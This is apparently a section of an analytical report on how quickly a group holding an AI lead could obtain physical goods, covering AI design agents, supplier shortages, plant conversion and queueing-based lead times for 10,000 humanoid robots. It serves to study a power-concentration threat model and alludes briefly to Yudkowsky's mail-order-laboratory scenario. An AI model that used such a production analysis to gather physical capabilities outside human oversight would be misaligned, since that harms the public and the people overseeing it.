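For mechanical parts, AI agents can now write and edit 3D models through design software and correct them after measuring the result. *AgentsCAD* (2026) uses such agents to adapt part designs for manufacture by a common kind of plastic 3D printing. There are better measurements for the next step, turning a model of a part into instructions for a milling machine. *MillBill* (2026) pairs a mid-sized open language model with conventional geometry software. The language model chooses operations, cutters and speeds, while the software computes the cutter's path, simulates the cut and returns any errors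 for correction. In simulated machining of 100 parts, the system left 97.4 percent of the intended surface within 0.1 mm of the design. The best agent that wrote its own geometry code, built on GPT-6 Astra, achieved 94.3 percent.

These results are further from finished parts than they may appear. A bracket with 2.6 percent of its surface out of tolerance may be scrap if the error falls on a bearing seat, and many precision parts need tolerances far tighter than 0.1 mm. The simulation tests only geometry, so it leaves out vibration, worn cutters and metal that bends under the clamp. Most of the improvement also came from the conventional software, which reached 97.0 percent without the language model. Still, the result is encouraging for a group that wants ordinary parts, because it suggests that software can now do much of a machine programmer's work.

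Platforms such as Xometry and SendCutSend already quoted prices for simple parts largely automatically before the current generation of AI. A designer can also use these sites to check a part for free, changing the design until the warnings disappear. For a complete product, the supplier's engineers still have to work out how to assemble hundreds of parts, which components they can get and how to test the result.

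### Rounds of making and testing

Better AI should reduce the number of failed designs, but many can still fail, as results from protein design show. The AI in Yudkowsky's mail-order laboratory also orders custom proteins by email. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* presented laboratory tests of small proteins designed to bind to five targets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) reports that the laboratory tested 322 designs and 35 of them (10.9 percent) bound. GPT-6.2 worked out the shapes, and specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked the most promising candidates. So about nine in ten designs failed even after computer screening, and binding is only the first thing a useful protein has to do.

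The same programme did much better when it modified proteins that already worked. OpenAI's models rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), and 128 of the 182 new versions (70 percent) bound. In a similar test on five therapeutic antibodies, 66 percent of the altered fragments could still bind. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap fits the pattern in manufactured goods, where changing a known product is much safer than inventing one.

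A low success rate matters less when many designs can be tested cheaply. If each design had an independent 10.9 percent chance of success, 26 designs would give about a 95 percent chance of at least one success, and a laboratory can test hundreds together. A customer can do some of this with circuit boards and 3D-printed parts by ordering ten variants at once. This doesn't work for a moulded case or a new gearbox, because each variant may need its own tooling. Ordering many variants also doesn't help with a fault that appears only when the parts run together, or only after 200 hours of use.

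Engineers then have to find the cause, change the design and try again. The group's AI might do the analysis in minutes, but a supplier still has to make the revised part, and has to fit each new order in among its other work.

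## Whether suppliers have capacity to sell

The second condition is capacity, because a supplier that knows how to make a product may still have no room for the job. In late 2026, how easily a buyer can find capacity depends heavily on the product.

### Installed, idle, allocated and convertible capacity

Installed capacity is everything a plant could make if all its equipment ran normally. Idle capacity is the part with no orders, which a new buyer can use immediately. Allocated capacity is the part the supplier has promised to other customers, so a new buyer gets it only if one of them waits or gives up its place. Convertible capacity makes other products but can switch to the buyer's after new tooling, testing and training.

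A new customer can infer almost nothing about how much capacity it could rent from a plant's total number of assembly lines. Suppose a robot company approaches a plant with ten lines. Seven work for two large laptop brands, two make games consoles whose sales are falling, and one is empty. The robot company could have the empty line now and perhaps a console line after the plant has refitted it. To get a laptop line, it would have to persuade the plant to upset a customer it has had for ten years.

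A factory with spare assembly capacity also needs parts, and it cannot build a product faster than the scarcest part arrives. Its spare capacity is therefore worth little to a buyer who cannot get circuit boards.

### The shortages of late 2026

At the end of October 2026, Foxconn's chairman Young Liu told CNBC that customers had booked all the firm's capacity for at least the next year and a half, according to 凤凰网's *富士康董事长刘扬伟：要拿下50%AI服务器市场* (2026). 快科技's *鸿海：未来18个月AI服务器产能已被订满* (2026) takes the remark to cover only AI servers, which seems right, since Liu was talking about demand for AI infrastructure. Foxconn makes about 40 percent of the world's AI servers. Liu said the firm does not build plants well ahead of demand because investing too much can ruin a company.

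Two weeks later he told investors that chips, memory and some other key components were in tight supply, and that demand would probably still exceed supply in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Taiwan’s Foxconn bullish on outlook but warns about supply chain tightness*, 2026). So Foxconn limits how much its customers can get, and also has trouble getting enough components itself.

TSMC is in a similar position with its most advanced chips. Its 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre processes and its CoWoS packaging were all in short supply in September (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). In October the company told investors that demand exceeded supply even after allowing for its customers' finances and the power available to their data centres. It expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*).

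TSMC has historically expanded its capacity by about 5 to 9 percent a year. It is now building much faster, with 13 plants planned in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. The transcript in 张's *台积电法说会* gives dates for the extra 3-nanometre plants: one in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and two more, in Taiwan and Japan, in 2028. Little of that output would arrive in time for a group that gained its AI lead today and held it for a year, and TSMC plans its capacity with existing customers years ahead.

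These complaints are about the newest processes. TSMC earned 21 percent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter from processes older than 7 nanometres. Many of the chips in a motor controller or a small drone are made with such processes. Liu's warning about chips was more general, so these older types may not be easy to get either.

The circuit-board shortage affects more products, because almost anything electronic needs a board. The Global Electronics Association, the industry's trade body, issued an alert on 18 November, *Growing Shortages Across the PCB Supply Chain* (2026). Demand exceeds supply at every stage from glass cloth and resin to finished boards, and the association expects no real relief before mid-2028, according to 财联社's *美国行业协会预警：全球电路板短缺危机正在蔓延* (2026). Board makers are adding capacity, mainly in Asia, but materials and production equipment are limiting how much they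 can add. The United States makes only about 3 percent of the world's boards and Europe 1 or 2 percent, so a group that wanted domestic suppliers would be competing for very little capacity.

AI servers take up so much of the supply partly because their boards have more layers, each of which adds material and factory time. One manufacturer estimates in TechRadar's *First RAM, now circuit boards* that they have three to five times as many layers as conventional boards. These boards also sell at higher margins. Some board makers have told existing customers that they will stop making standard boards, according to Evertiq's *AI infrastructure boom reshapes electronics supply chain, says in4ma* (2026), which summarises work by the market researcher in4ma.

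Even large buyers such as PC makers are struggling to get enough boards. Worldwide PC shipments fell 20.1 percent year on year in the third quarter, to 62.7 million, with HP down 30.9 percent and Dell down 25 percent, and they will probably fall again in 2027. Yet an executive at an American PC maker told Nikkei, according to TechRadar, that the company was still having trouble getting enough boards. HP and Dell are among the firms struggling to secure boards for 2027. Canon, also a large customer, has doubled its estimate of the sales its medical business will lose to the shortage, to about ¥90 billion.

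Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite* attributes the fall to a lack of chips, and the market researcher IDC attributes part of it to distributors selling off stock they had bought early, so weaker demand is not the only cause. Some PC makers would presumably build more if they could, but they cannot get enough boards even for their reduced plans, so the boards are going to other buyers.

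Memory chips are in short supply for the same reason. TechRadar reports that data centres are on course to take 70 percent of high-end memory chips in 2026. Samsung has warned that the shortage could last until 2028. Nearly every computer, phone or robot with an operating system needs some memory, though a simple drone may need very little.

### How good the evidence is

Some of the most alarming claims are weakly supported. Headlines about board orders taking 30 months are based on one unnamed supplier's description of some of its orders. Another unnamed board maker told Nikkei that it would not fill a new order until late 2028. The PC executive and the supply-chain sources behind Chen's account of which customers get TSMC's capacity are also unnamed.

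The named sources have interests of their own. Liu was promoting his firm's prospects. So was TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, when he said the shortfall in advanced capacity was far larger than outsiders imagine, as TechNews' *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大* (2026) reported in July. The Global Electronics Association wants governments to subsidise board making. Acer's chairman, Jason Chen, has accused memory makers of exaggerating talk of shortages until 2030 to protect their margins.

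The market researcher TrendForce is less pessimistic about laptops. It thinks the main problem for 2027 is no longer getting components but whether consumers will pay for them, according to Evertiq's *Rising component costs could push notebook shipments lower in 2027* (2026). This need not contradict the complaints about boards, because parts could be available at prices that a very rich buyer can afford but a laptop brand with thin margins can't.

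The broad picture of a shortage still seems solid, because buyers such as Canon have no reason to exaggerate a shortage that makes their own results worse.

### Where the slack probably is

Some assembly lines probably have spare capacity. Liu expects a "K-shaped" market in 2027, with AI data centres growing and other sectors shrinking (Tu, 2026, *Foxconn sees double-digit growth amid 2027 K-shaped AI market*). The fall in PC shipments amounts to nearly 16 million fewer machines in a quarter, and the lines that used to assemble them are presumably either idle or making something else, though nobody has published a count of idle lines. If some are idle, a group that brought its own boards and memory could probably find a manufacturer to assemble its product.

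Machine shops have a different kind of slack, in the hours when their machines are idle. American factories as a whole ran at about 76 percent of capacity in late 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's index, a couple of points below the long-run average. The index defines capacity as the output a plant could sustain on a realistic work schedule, so it leaves out many of these idle hours. A shop that runs one eight-hour shift five days a week uses its machines for at most 40 of the week's 168 hours, or 24 percent.

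A group that wants 10,000 small machines, each with ten milled parts that take five minutes apiece to cut, would need about 8,300 hours of machine time. Fifty milling machines running a single shift could do that in a month, and Chris Power counts about 4,000 American shops in high-precision work alone. Parts that take an hour each would need twelve times as much machine time, and an idle machine also needs a machinist, who may be harder to find than the machine. But a lack of capacity is unlikely to stop a group that wants ordinary metal parts in these quantities.

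On-demand platforms make this slack easy to reach, but they are much smaller than the electronics manufacturers. Xometry had revenue of about $546 million in 2024 and roughly 68,000 active buyers, so the average buyer spent around $8,000. Protolabs, which runs its own highly automated plants, had revenue of about $501 million, and its average spending per buyer was similar. Together with SendCutSend's $100 million, their revenue comes to about half a percent of Foxconn's. A platform used to jobs of a few thousand dollars could take a million-dollar order by spreading it over many shops, but it could not take over the work of a large assembly plant.

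### How suppliers share out scarce capacity

When a supplier cannot serve everybody, it first has to honour its contracts. TechRadar expects buyers with long-term agreements to fare best in the board shortage, and smaller makers of motherboards and graphics cards to fare worst. A buyer who signed a contract two years ago will therefore be served before one who makes a larger offer today, unless the supplier is willing to pay damages for breaking the contract.

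Suppliers also commonly allocate scarce capacity by past volume. Suppose two customers normally buy 600 and 400 units a month and the factory can make only 800. Under a proportional rule, each gets 80 percent of its usual volume, or 480 and 320 units, and a newcomer with no past purchases gets nothing. Customers who know that rationing is coming tend to order more than they need, so suppliers learn to distrust sudden large orders. TSMC has even sent teams to American data-centre sites to check on construction and power.

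Customers can move up the queue by paying deposits or placing non-cancellable orders, which shift the risk of expansion onto the buyer. Amazon has gone further and bought a stake in a board maker. According to in4ma, "marginal capacity follows the money". It estimates that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft will together spend $700 billion to $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025. The 2026 total would exceed the EMS industry's yearly revenue.

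Contract manufacturers have thin margins, so a customer who pays above the usual price is attractive. Foxconn's net margin is 2.3 percent and Wistron's is 1.25 percent, according to Evertiq. If a customer pays 5 percent extra for a job that normally earns 2.3 percent, and the job costs no more to do, the supplier's profit on it roughly triples before tax. That is a strong reason to find room for the job, though less of a reason to let down a customer who brings in billions every year.

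TSMC is under much less pressure to accommodate customers. Its gross margin is around 66 percent, and *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company is asserting its bargaining power more openly. *AI server supply chain ramps up capital, talent, and capacity* (Lee, 2026) reports that the largest server makers are also gaining leverage over their customers.

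Shortages constrain large orders much more than small ones. If 10,000 drones each need a $20 board and the price triples, the extra cost is $400,000, which a frontier AI company would hardly notice, and 10,000 small boards are a tiny share of world output. During the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, the head of the chip-equipment maker ASML said that a large industrial company had been buying washing machines to take the chips out of them. Such workarounds can supply thousands of units, but not millions, or 50,000 AI servers, because orders that large can be filled only if other buyers go without.

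### An AI company's place in the queue

This section has so far treated the group as a newcomer, but if its members lead a frontier AI company, many of these suppliers already know them. The companies that such a group would probably lead are among the customers crowding others out of the board market. Liu said that demand for AI servers comes mainly from developers of AI models and from cloud companies. in4ma lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the firms whose building programmes are adding to the shortage, and by November 2026 Foxconn was working on a new tie-up with OpenAI.

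If the group wants more computers, it has a large advantage because it has already placed orders, or buys from cloud companies that have, and its suppliers expect it to grow. Suppliers can also shift capacity towards a favoured customer. Nvidia and Apple still dominate TSMC's advanced output, by Chen's account, but Amazon's cloud business recently got more 3-nanometre capacity after it sent TSMC more finished AI chip designs.

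The advantage is smaller for robots and drones. An AI company's allocation is for specific chips, memory, packaging and server racks, often held in the name of Nvidia or a cloud company, and the AI company cannot exchange it for gear reducers or motors. Production lines for server racks are not set up to build robots either.

Boards are a partial exception. AI server boards compete with car and consumer boards for the same production lines and raw materials, so a board maker could run a small batch of robot boards for a server customer. Suppliers often take on small, awkward jobs to please large customers, so the leaders of an AI company could probably ask for 10,000 control boards as a favour. A few million boards would use up capacity that the company needs for its servers, and its leaders would have to decide whether robots were worth slowing the growth of their own AI.

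### Converting other plants

If the right plant has no spare capacity, the group might pay a different one to switch to its product. The usual historical example is Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan, which made B-24 bombers during the Second World War. Ford began work on the site in the spring of 1941, and the first complete bomber came off the line about 17 months later, in September 1942. By the end of that year the plant had built only 56. Production peaked in the spring of 1944 at 428 in a month, close to the one an hour that Ford had promised. The workforce passed 40,000 at one stage.

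Willow Run was a new factory, but Ford converted its existing organisation to run it, using engineers, toolmakers and managers who knew how to mass-produce cars. Even with their experience, and although the building went up quickly, most of the three years went on tooling, training workers and finding housing for them. Ford had also invested in hard steel dies, as a car maker would, and had to rework them whenever the air force changed the design.

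General Motors did much better with ventilators in 2020. It announced a partnership with Ventec, a small manufacturer near Seattle, on 20 March, and refitted an electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana. The first ventilators went to hospitals in mid-April. The government ordered 30,000 for $489 million, and the partners finished them around the start of September, after 154 days. They averaged 195 a day, roughly what Ventec alone had been making in a month.

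Several things made this fast. Ventec had a finished design that already worked, and a ventilator has hundreds of parts, compared with hundreds of thousands in a bomber. The plant already handled electronics. The pandemic had just shut GM's car factories, so GM had idle workers and suppliers. The federal government had invoked the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders ahead of other customers'. A private group would not have that power, and in late 2026 it would compete for parts with the richest companies in the world.

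A few months may be enough to convert a plant to make a known, moderately complex product if the parts are available, but a new and complicated machine could take years. Converting a laptop line to make robot control units looks closer to the ventilator case. Converting a car factory to make humanoid robots falls in between, and the time it takes depends largely on whether other plants can supply the joints.

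### How many robots converted plants could make

Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, estimates in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) that converting the world's car factories might yield a billion robots a year in under five years. As a rough check, the world makes about 90 million cars a year at around 1.5 tonnes each, and the same mass would make almost two billion 70-kilogram robots.

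But comparing cars and robots by weight overstates how many robots car factories could make. Much of a car's mass is pressed steel, and the presses and paint shops would be of little use for robots. The makers of reducers, motors and bearings would also have to expand enormously. Todd's number is better read as an estimate of what a whole industrial economy could produce if it committed itself to the task than as what a customer could order.

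The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025. Reaching a billion a year from there would take about 16 doublings, or one about every four months to get there in five years. Forethought notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was high. It cites Todd's work to support its own, more cautious claim that producing millions of humanoids would take years even with a perfect design.

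Contract manufacturers build humanoids, but only on a small scale so far. Jabil agreed in 2025 to make Apptronik's Apollo robot. Lens Technology, better known for phone glass, has assembled a model for AgiBot, which shipped the most humanoids of any firm in 2025. Figure, another developer, chose instead to build its own plant, initially designed to make up to 12,000 robots a year. A group that wanted 10,000 humanoids in 2025 would have needed about three-quarters of the world's output. Production has been growing fast, so the share would be smaller now, though it would still be substantial.

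### Getting more from the same workers

The other way to get more from existing plants is to run them better. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and his colleague Rose Hadshar describe a stage they call AI-directed human labour, in which workers wear phones or other sensors and AI systems watch the work and advise each person in real time. The systems also improve the factory's processes and coordinate large projects. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold before any new robots are added. If that is right and the increase comes quickly, the shortages described above might not matter much.

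The estimate multiplies three factors: 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run organisations and 2 for a larger manual workforce. The product is 12, rounded to 10. The whole paper is presented as a rough research note. Its estimate is of the gain for an entire economy, but a group placing orders would need to know what would happen at a few particular suppliers.

The factor for individual workers comes mainly from studies of how much output varies between workers within a firm, mostly in manual jobs. In one study, the standard deviation was about 20 percent of average output, so a worker three standard deviations above average, roughly the best in 700, would produce 1.6 times the average. In a similar study, the figure would be 1.9. To double output, AI advice would therefore have to make the typical worker slightly better than the best of 700 today. Some of the difference between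 the two probably comes from dexterity and stamina, which advice cannot supply.

Machine time also limits the gain. If making a part takes 60 percent machine time and 40 percent worker time, doubling the worker's speed cuts the total to 80 percent of the original, so output rises by a quarter. On a paced assembly line, one fast worker just waits for the next unit. The factor of 2 looks most plausible for work done largely by hand, such as repair or building prototypes.

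For organisations, Davidson and Hadshar use studies in which a firm two standard deviations above the average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. They stop at two standard deviations because AI without advanced robots cannot quickly improve things like the quality of a firm's equipment. That is sensible, but a firm may be ahead for other reasons that AI cannot quickly copy, such as better products or higher prices. The best suppliers, such as TSMC and Foxconn, have also already made most of these organisational improvements.

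*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom et al., 2013) reports a smaller gain from an experiment in which consultants helped randomly chosen Indian textile plants improve quality control, stock-keeping and maintenance. In the first year, productivity rose 17 percent relative to plants that got much less help. The plants were poorly run, so there was plenty to fix. Very capable AI might achieve a good deal more than consultants, because it could work at every machine all day and redesign the process itself, but 200 percent would still be a far larger gain than the experiment found.

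The last factor depends on large numbers of people moving into manual jobs after AI takes over their office work. Forethought offers little evidence for this factor beyond the remark that it "could easily be another 2X". Workers might move this way across an economy over several years, but they would not fill a supplier's night shift within a few months, and a plant that already runs day and night has no spare machines for them. But a shop that runs a single shift could double its output on the same equipment if it could find and train a second crew.

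More cautious numbers give a very different result. With 1.25 for workers, 1.17 for management and 2 for a second shift, a one-shift machine shop would produce about 2.9 times as much, and a plant that already works round the clock about 1.5 times as much. These numbers are also guesses, and the factors overlap because training workers well is part of running a firm well. Davidson and Hadshar are more cautious elsewhere in the paper. When they estimate how fast robots could multiply, they call a sixfold gain from the first two factors "aggressive" and use two to four.

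The gains would also be largest at small machine shops, which have the most room to improve. But the group needs the gains least there, because these shops already have time to sell. For circuit boards, the shortage starts with glass cloth, resin and copper foil, and better advice to assembly-line workers would not increase the supply of these materials. TechRadar reports that the chairman of the Taiwanese board maker Unimicron expects some key materials to fall about 20 percent short of demand in 2027. One Japanese firm, Nittobo, makes roughly 90 percent of a special glass used in advanced chip packages. Davidson and Hadshar reply that economies have always found ways round scarce resources by using less, substituting others or mining more. That is a fair answer over a decade, but a group with a one-year lead may not have time to wait for a substitute.

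The supplier would also have to let the group use its AI in the factory. If output did rise, customers with contracts would have first claim on it, so the group would need to agree on its share with the supplier before switching the system on.

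## How long orders take

The third condition is time. A supplier with the skill and capacity to fill an order may still deliver it after the group's AI lead has ended. A sheet-metal bracket takes a few days, but a new robot with several hundred kinds of parts could take anywhere from most of a year to more than three years.

### The parts of lead time

Lead time has six main parts: design rounds, queue, tooling, making, testing and shipping. The queue is the time an order waits for a free machine or production line, while making covers only the hours when machines and workers are working on the goods.

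These times recur with every design round, because each new version has to be queued, made and tested. If a round takes a week of design, three weeks in a machine shop's queue, a week of cutting and a week of tests, three rounds take 18 weeks. An AI that designed instantly would cut this to 15 weeks, while one that worked no faster than people but needed only two rounds would cut it to 12. Getting the design right in fewer rounds therefore saves more time than designing faster, at least when the supplier is busy.

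Tooling can make each part much faster to produce, but a mould can take months to make, so it may not speed up a single order. The robot maker Figure cut the time per part more than 30,000-fold by switching to tooled processes, according to humanoid.guide (2026), a website that sells market reports on humanoid robots. That is roughly the difference between a week and 20 seconds. Milling ten thousand parts at an hour each would keep 50 machines busy for five weeks, at 40 hours a week. A group in a hurry could pay for milling instead of a mould, if the part's shape allows it.

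### Why busy suppliers are so slow

Two results from queueing theory help to estimate the wait. Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, gives the average time a job spends with a supplier:

waiting time = backlog ÷ output rate

A shop with 60 jobs in hand that finishes five a week takes 12 weeks on average to complete a job. Dividing the backlog by the rate of completion gives the average wait for almost any kind of supplier, as long as the backlog stays roughly steady. Foxconn has made the same kind of estimate, saying that customers have booked 18 months of its AI-server capacity. A newcomer at the back of that queue would wait about 18 months.

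The other result shows how the wait grows as a supplier gets busier. If u is the share of capacity in use, the average wait before work starts is u/(1 − u) times the length of an average job. For jobs that take a week:

| Capacity in use | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 week |
| 80% | 4 weeks |
| 90% | 9 weeks |
| 95% | 19 weeks |
| 98% | 49 weeks |

When a shop goes from being busy 95 percent of the time to 98 percent, the wait grows by 30 weeks because the shop has less idle time to catch up after a burst of orders or an unusually long job. A shop with 20 percent of its time free catches up quickly, while one with 2 percent free may still be working through the last burst when the next one comes.

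The formula assumes a single machine that takes jobs in order of arrival. It also assumes that orders arrive at random, job lengths vary widely around the average (following an exponential distribution), no customer gives up, and the shop has run at the same load for a long time. Real suppliers often do better. If every job took exactly a week, the wait at 95 percent load would halve to about nine and a half weeks. With ten identical machines sharing one queue, it would be under two weeks, because a long job blocks only one of them. This is one reason a platform with many shops can deliver quickly. In all these cases, the wait still rises steeply near full capacity.

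The formula doesn't work when orders exceed output, because the queue never settles. If orders ran 10 percent above output for a year, the backlog would grow by about five weeks of work. Orders for circuit boards seem to be exceeding output. A director at the chip company Broadcom told Nikkei in April that lead times for boards had gone from six weeks to six months, as TechRadar reports. Orders would have to exceed output by nearly 40 percent to add those 20 weeks within a year. Some of the orders are probably duplicates from customers who fear rationing, and the queue would shrink quickly if those customers cancelled them.

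### An order for 10,000 robots

One example is an order for 10,000 general-purpose humanoid robots, the kind a company might want for warehouse work. The quantity matches Davidson's guess for drones.

An order for 10,000 humanoid robots would have taken most of the world's output in 2025, but it would take only about a sixth of the output expected in 2026. Makers delivered around 19,100 in the first half of 2026, and researchers expect about 60,000 for the whole year, according to The News International's *Study reveals Germany's edge in humanoid robot parts* (2026). China supplied 97 percent of the robots delivered in the first half, so a buyer would find very few made elsewhere. The Munich company Agile Robots plans to make only 1,000 to 2,000 compact humanoids next year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Agile Robots prévoit jusqu'à 2 000 humanoïdes de recherche* (2026).

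A customer can get a few standard robots quickly. Robotics Center of Silicon Valley's *Humanoid Robot Supply Chain in 2026* (2026) estimates a wait of four to eight weeks for Unitree, a large Chinese maker, and 12 to 24 weeks for mid-tier makers. These estimates come from one blog and are of little use for predicting how long bulk orders take. AgiBot delivered 8,400 robots in the first half of 2026, or 1,400 a month. At that rate, an order for 10,000 would take its entire output for about seven months.

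If the group wants its own design, it has to order the parts. A full-size humanoid has 28 to 44 joints, according to a humanoid.guide report on motors and gears (2026). Each joint needs a motor, a gearbox or screw, bearings, a sensor and drive electronics. At 30 joints per robot, the whole order needs 300,000 joints.

The moving parts are probably the hardest to get. Ciupek (2026), in *Lieferkette für humanoide Roboter*, calls mechanics the surprising bottleneck. Many leg joints use planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong push. These screws make up about a fifth of the cost of a humanoid's parts. humanoid.guide expects a shortage of thread-grinding capacity to limit output until 2027 or 2028, and gives lead times of up to 14 months. The 14-month figure might describe the grinding machines as much as the parts, so it is best treated as an upper estimate.

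According to the same report, one precision grinding machine makes only six to eight wave generators a day. A wave generator is the oval core of a strain wave gearbox, the compact type that Harmonic Drive Systems is known for. If half the joints use these gearboxes, the order needs 150,000 wave generators. At seven a day, that takes about 21,400 machine-days, or seven months for 100 machines used only for this order.

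In June, the wait for circuit boards was more than 20 weeks, according to Wang (2026), in *AI demand strains PCB supply chains, lead times stretch past 20 weeks*. In the worst report, Evertiq's *AI data centres are consuming PCBs* (2026), Didrik Bech of the board supplier Confidee said that one of China's largest makers of AI boards had told customers that orders placed after 10 July would not arrive before 2028. Bech has a commercial interest, since he sells boards. A robot's boards are simpler than a server's but need some of the same materials. Waits for passive components, such as resistors and capacitors, have also grown sharply, according to Wang (2026), in *AI boom pushes PCB, passive component lead times into a new normal*.

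| Part | Quantity | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Precision gearboxes and roller screws | 300,000 | Up to 14 months (humanoid.guide) |
| Circuit boards | 350,000 (assumed) | More than 20 weeks (Wang) to six months (TechRadar); 2028 at one maker (Evertiq) |
| Motors, bearings and joint sensors | 300,000 sets | 3 to 6 months (assumed) |
| Processors, memory and motor-control chips | Several per board | From stock, or up to 6 months (assumed) |
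| Battery packs | 10,000 | 2 to 4 months (assumed) |
| Frames and covers | 10,000 sets | 2 to 4 months with tooling (assumed) |

### Finding the critical path

The group can order most of these parts at the same time, so the delivery date depends on the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. Project planners call this chain the critical path. Shortening any other step doesn't change the date.

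The estimate below includes a first prototype and two redesigns, the second of which uses production tooling. All figures are in months.

| Step | Best case | Worst case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and quotation | 0.5 | 2 | Assumed |
| First prototypes and tests | 1.5 | 3 | Assumed |
| First redesign, with new samples | 1.5 | 3 | Assumed |
| Second redesign, with production tooling | 2.5 | 5 | Assumed |
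| Further wait for joint parts | 0 | 14 | Best case assumed; worst case from humanoid.guide |
| Assembling and testing 10,000 robots | 4 | 10 | Assumed: 2,500 or 1,000 a month |
| Shipping | 0.5 | 1.5 | Assumed: by air or by sea |
| **Total** | **10.5** | **38.5** | |

In the best case, the group chooses a standard gearbox and orders all 300,000 joint parts in month 2, after the first prototypes. The parts start to arrive in month 6, just as the second redesign is finished. Neither redesign can change the joints, or the group will have a large stock of the wrong gearbox. The first robots also come off the line in month 6, so the group would have a few thousand of them well before the order is complete.

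This is very optimistic. It requires four-month deliveries of joint parts and boards during a shortage of both, and assembly at nearly twice AgiBot's average rate. An experienced electronics manufacturer with several lines might reach that rate, but probably not with a product it has never built.

If boards take six months instead of four, the total rises to 12.5 months. If the joint parts take 14 months, they arrive in month 16 and the last robots arrive in month 20.5, even if everything else is on time. The design would then be ready ten months before the parts, so an AI that finished it in a day would not speed up delivery unless it also ordered the joint parts sooner.

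The worst case differs mainly in that the group waits until the design is final, in month 13, before ordering the joint parts, perhaps because the second redesign changes the gearbox. This is a real danger. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* reports that most robot makers have to build components themselves or develop them with a few partners, and repeat costly redesign work for each new robot. Unlike standard laptop parts, standard joints that suit any humanoid don't exist yet.

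### Paying to go first

An AI company could try to pay suppliers to do its orders first. Under the same assumptions as before, if a supplier always starts waiting priority jobs before others, priority jobs wait an average of u/(1 − p) job lengths, where p is the share of the supplier's capacity they use. At 95 percent use, with 10 percent of capacity going to priority jobs, a one-week priority job waits about a week on average instead of 19. The average wait for everyone else rises from 19 weeks to 21.

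A supplier could charge one customer a good deal for delivering 18 weeks sooner, and delay the others by only two weeks each. But the advantage shrinks as more customers buy priority. If priority jobs take half the capacity, they wait about two weeks and the others wait 38, a delay the supplier would have trouble explaining to its regular customers. Many other buyers of boards and advanced chips can afford to pay for priority. Bech told Evertiq that factories no longer quote a fixed price for boards due next year, so even a customer who has ordered early doesn't know what it will pay.

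The formula also assumes that each priority job is small. An order that needs 100 grinding machines for seven months cannot fit between other jobs, so the supplier would have to cancel or postpone other customers' work and compensate them. A group might get a laptop brand's place on an assembly line by paying the brand more than its expected profit, but it would find fewer sellers of joint parts, because other robot makers need those parts for their own launches.

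Priority also doesn't shorten the processing itself. Chip foundries sell a service called hot lots, which moves a customer's wafers to the front of the queue at every machine. This removes much of the waiting inside the factory, but the wafers still have to go through hundreds of process steps.

### What AI can shorten

AI would help most with the office work. Davidson and colleagues calculate that an AI thinking ten times as fast as a person, without stopping, would do about 30 days of human thinking in a day. It could prepare a complete set of drawings overnight, answer a supplier's questions within minutes and compare quotations from thousands of shops. When a test fails, it could go through all the measurements at once. These tasks take up much of a design round at an ordinary company, partly because engineers have other things to do.

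Finding substitutes may help more than all of this, because it can change the critical path. For example, the group could put two conventional seven-joint industrial arms on a wheeled base. Each robot would then need 14 joints instead of 30, or 140,000 for the whole order, and wouldn't need roller screws for legs. But it couldn't climb stairs or cross rough ground. The group could also design several versions of a joint around different makers' gearboxes and use whichever arrived first, though each version would need testing.

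AI could also shorten some queues by helping suppliers schedule jobs more evenly. Waits depend on how irregular the work is as well as how much there is, so a supplier with a steadier schedule would deliver sooner with the same machines. This only works while the supplier has spare capacity; once orders exceed output, better scheduling helps mainly by raising output slightly.

AI can do much less about steps that take a fixed time. A wafer typically spends around three months in a chip plant. Glue has to cure, and battery makers store new cells for days or weeks to find the ones that lose charge. A cargo aircraft takes most of a day to get from Asia to America, and a container ship takes weeks. Air freight would be practical for this order. Ten thousand 60-kilogram robots weigh 600 tonnes, which is about six loads for a large freighter by weight, though perhaps twice as many by volume.

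Endurance tests are also slow. Running a robot for 1,000 hours takes six weeks. Testing 100 robots for ten hours each gives the same total but does not reveal parts that wear out after 500 hours. This matters because some parts in the leading Chinese robots last only "one or two weeks" under heavy use, according to Sebastian Reitelshöfer of the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, quoted in The News International. Engineers can speed up wear with heavier loads or higher temperatures, and better simulation would reduce the number of tests. A warehouse operator would still need most of this testing, but a customer who needed the robots for only a few days could skip much of it.

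A much more capable AI might find a quicker way to make the part. In August 2026, Schaeffler, a German bearing maker, presented a strain wave gearbox for humanoids. It forms the gearbox's teeth instead of cutting them, which it says saves more than 75 percent of the material and more than 25 percent of the cost. If the process works in volume, it could ease the grinding shortage. Schaeffler does not expect to start mass production until 2027 (The Robot Report, *Schaeffler plans to mass produce gearboxes for humanoid robots in 2027*, 2026), and The News International reports that it will not start until the middle of that year. Even an established manufacturer with its own plants and toolmakers therefore needs most of a year after the invention to start mass production. AI might shorten that, but someone would still have to build and adjust the new machines.

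### How long building takes

Whether ordering saves time depends on what the group would otherwise have to build. A machine shop is the quickest to build. Hadrian, an automated parts maker, announced a 270,000-square-foot factory in Mesa, Arizona, in July 2025 and planned to open it about six months later, in January 2026. That schedule presumably relies on an existing building and machines ordered in advance.

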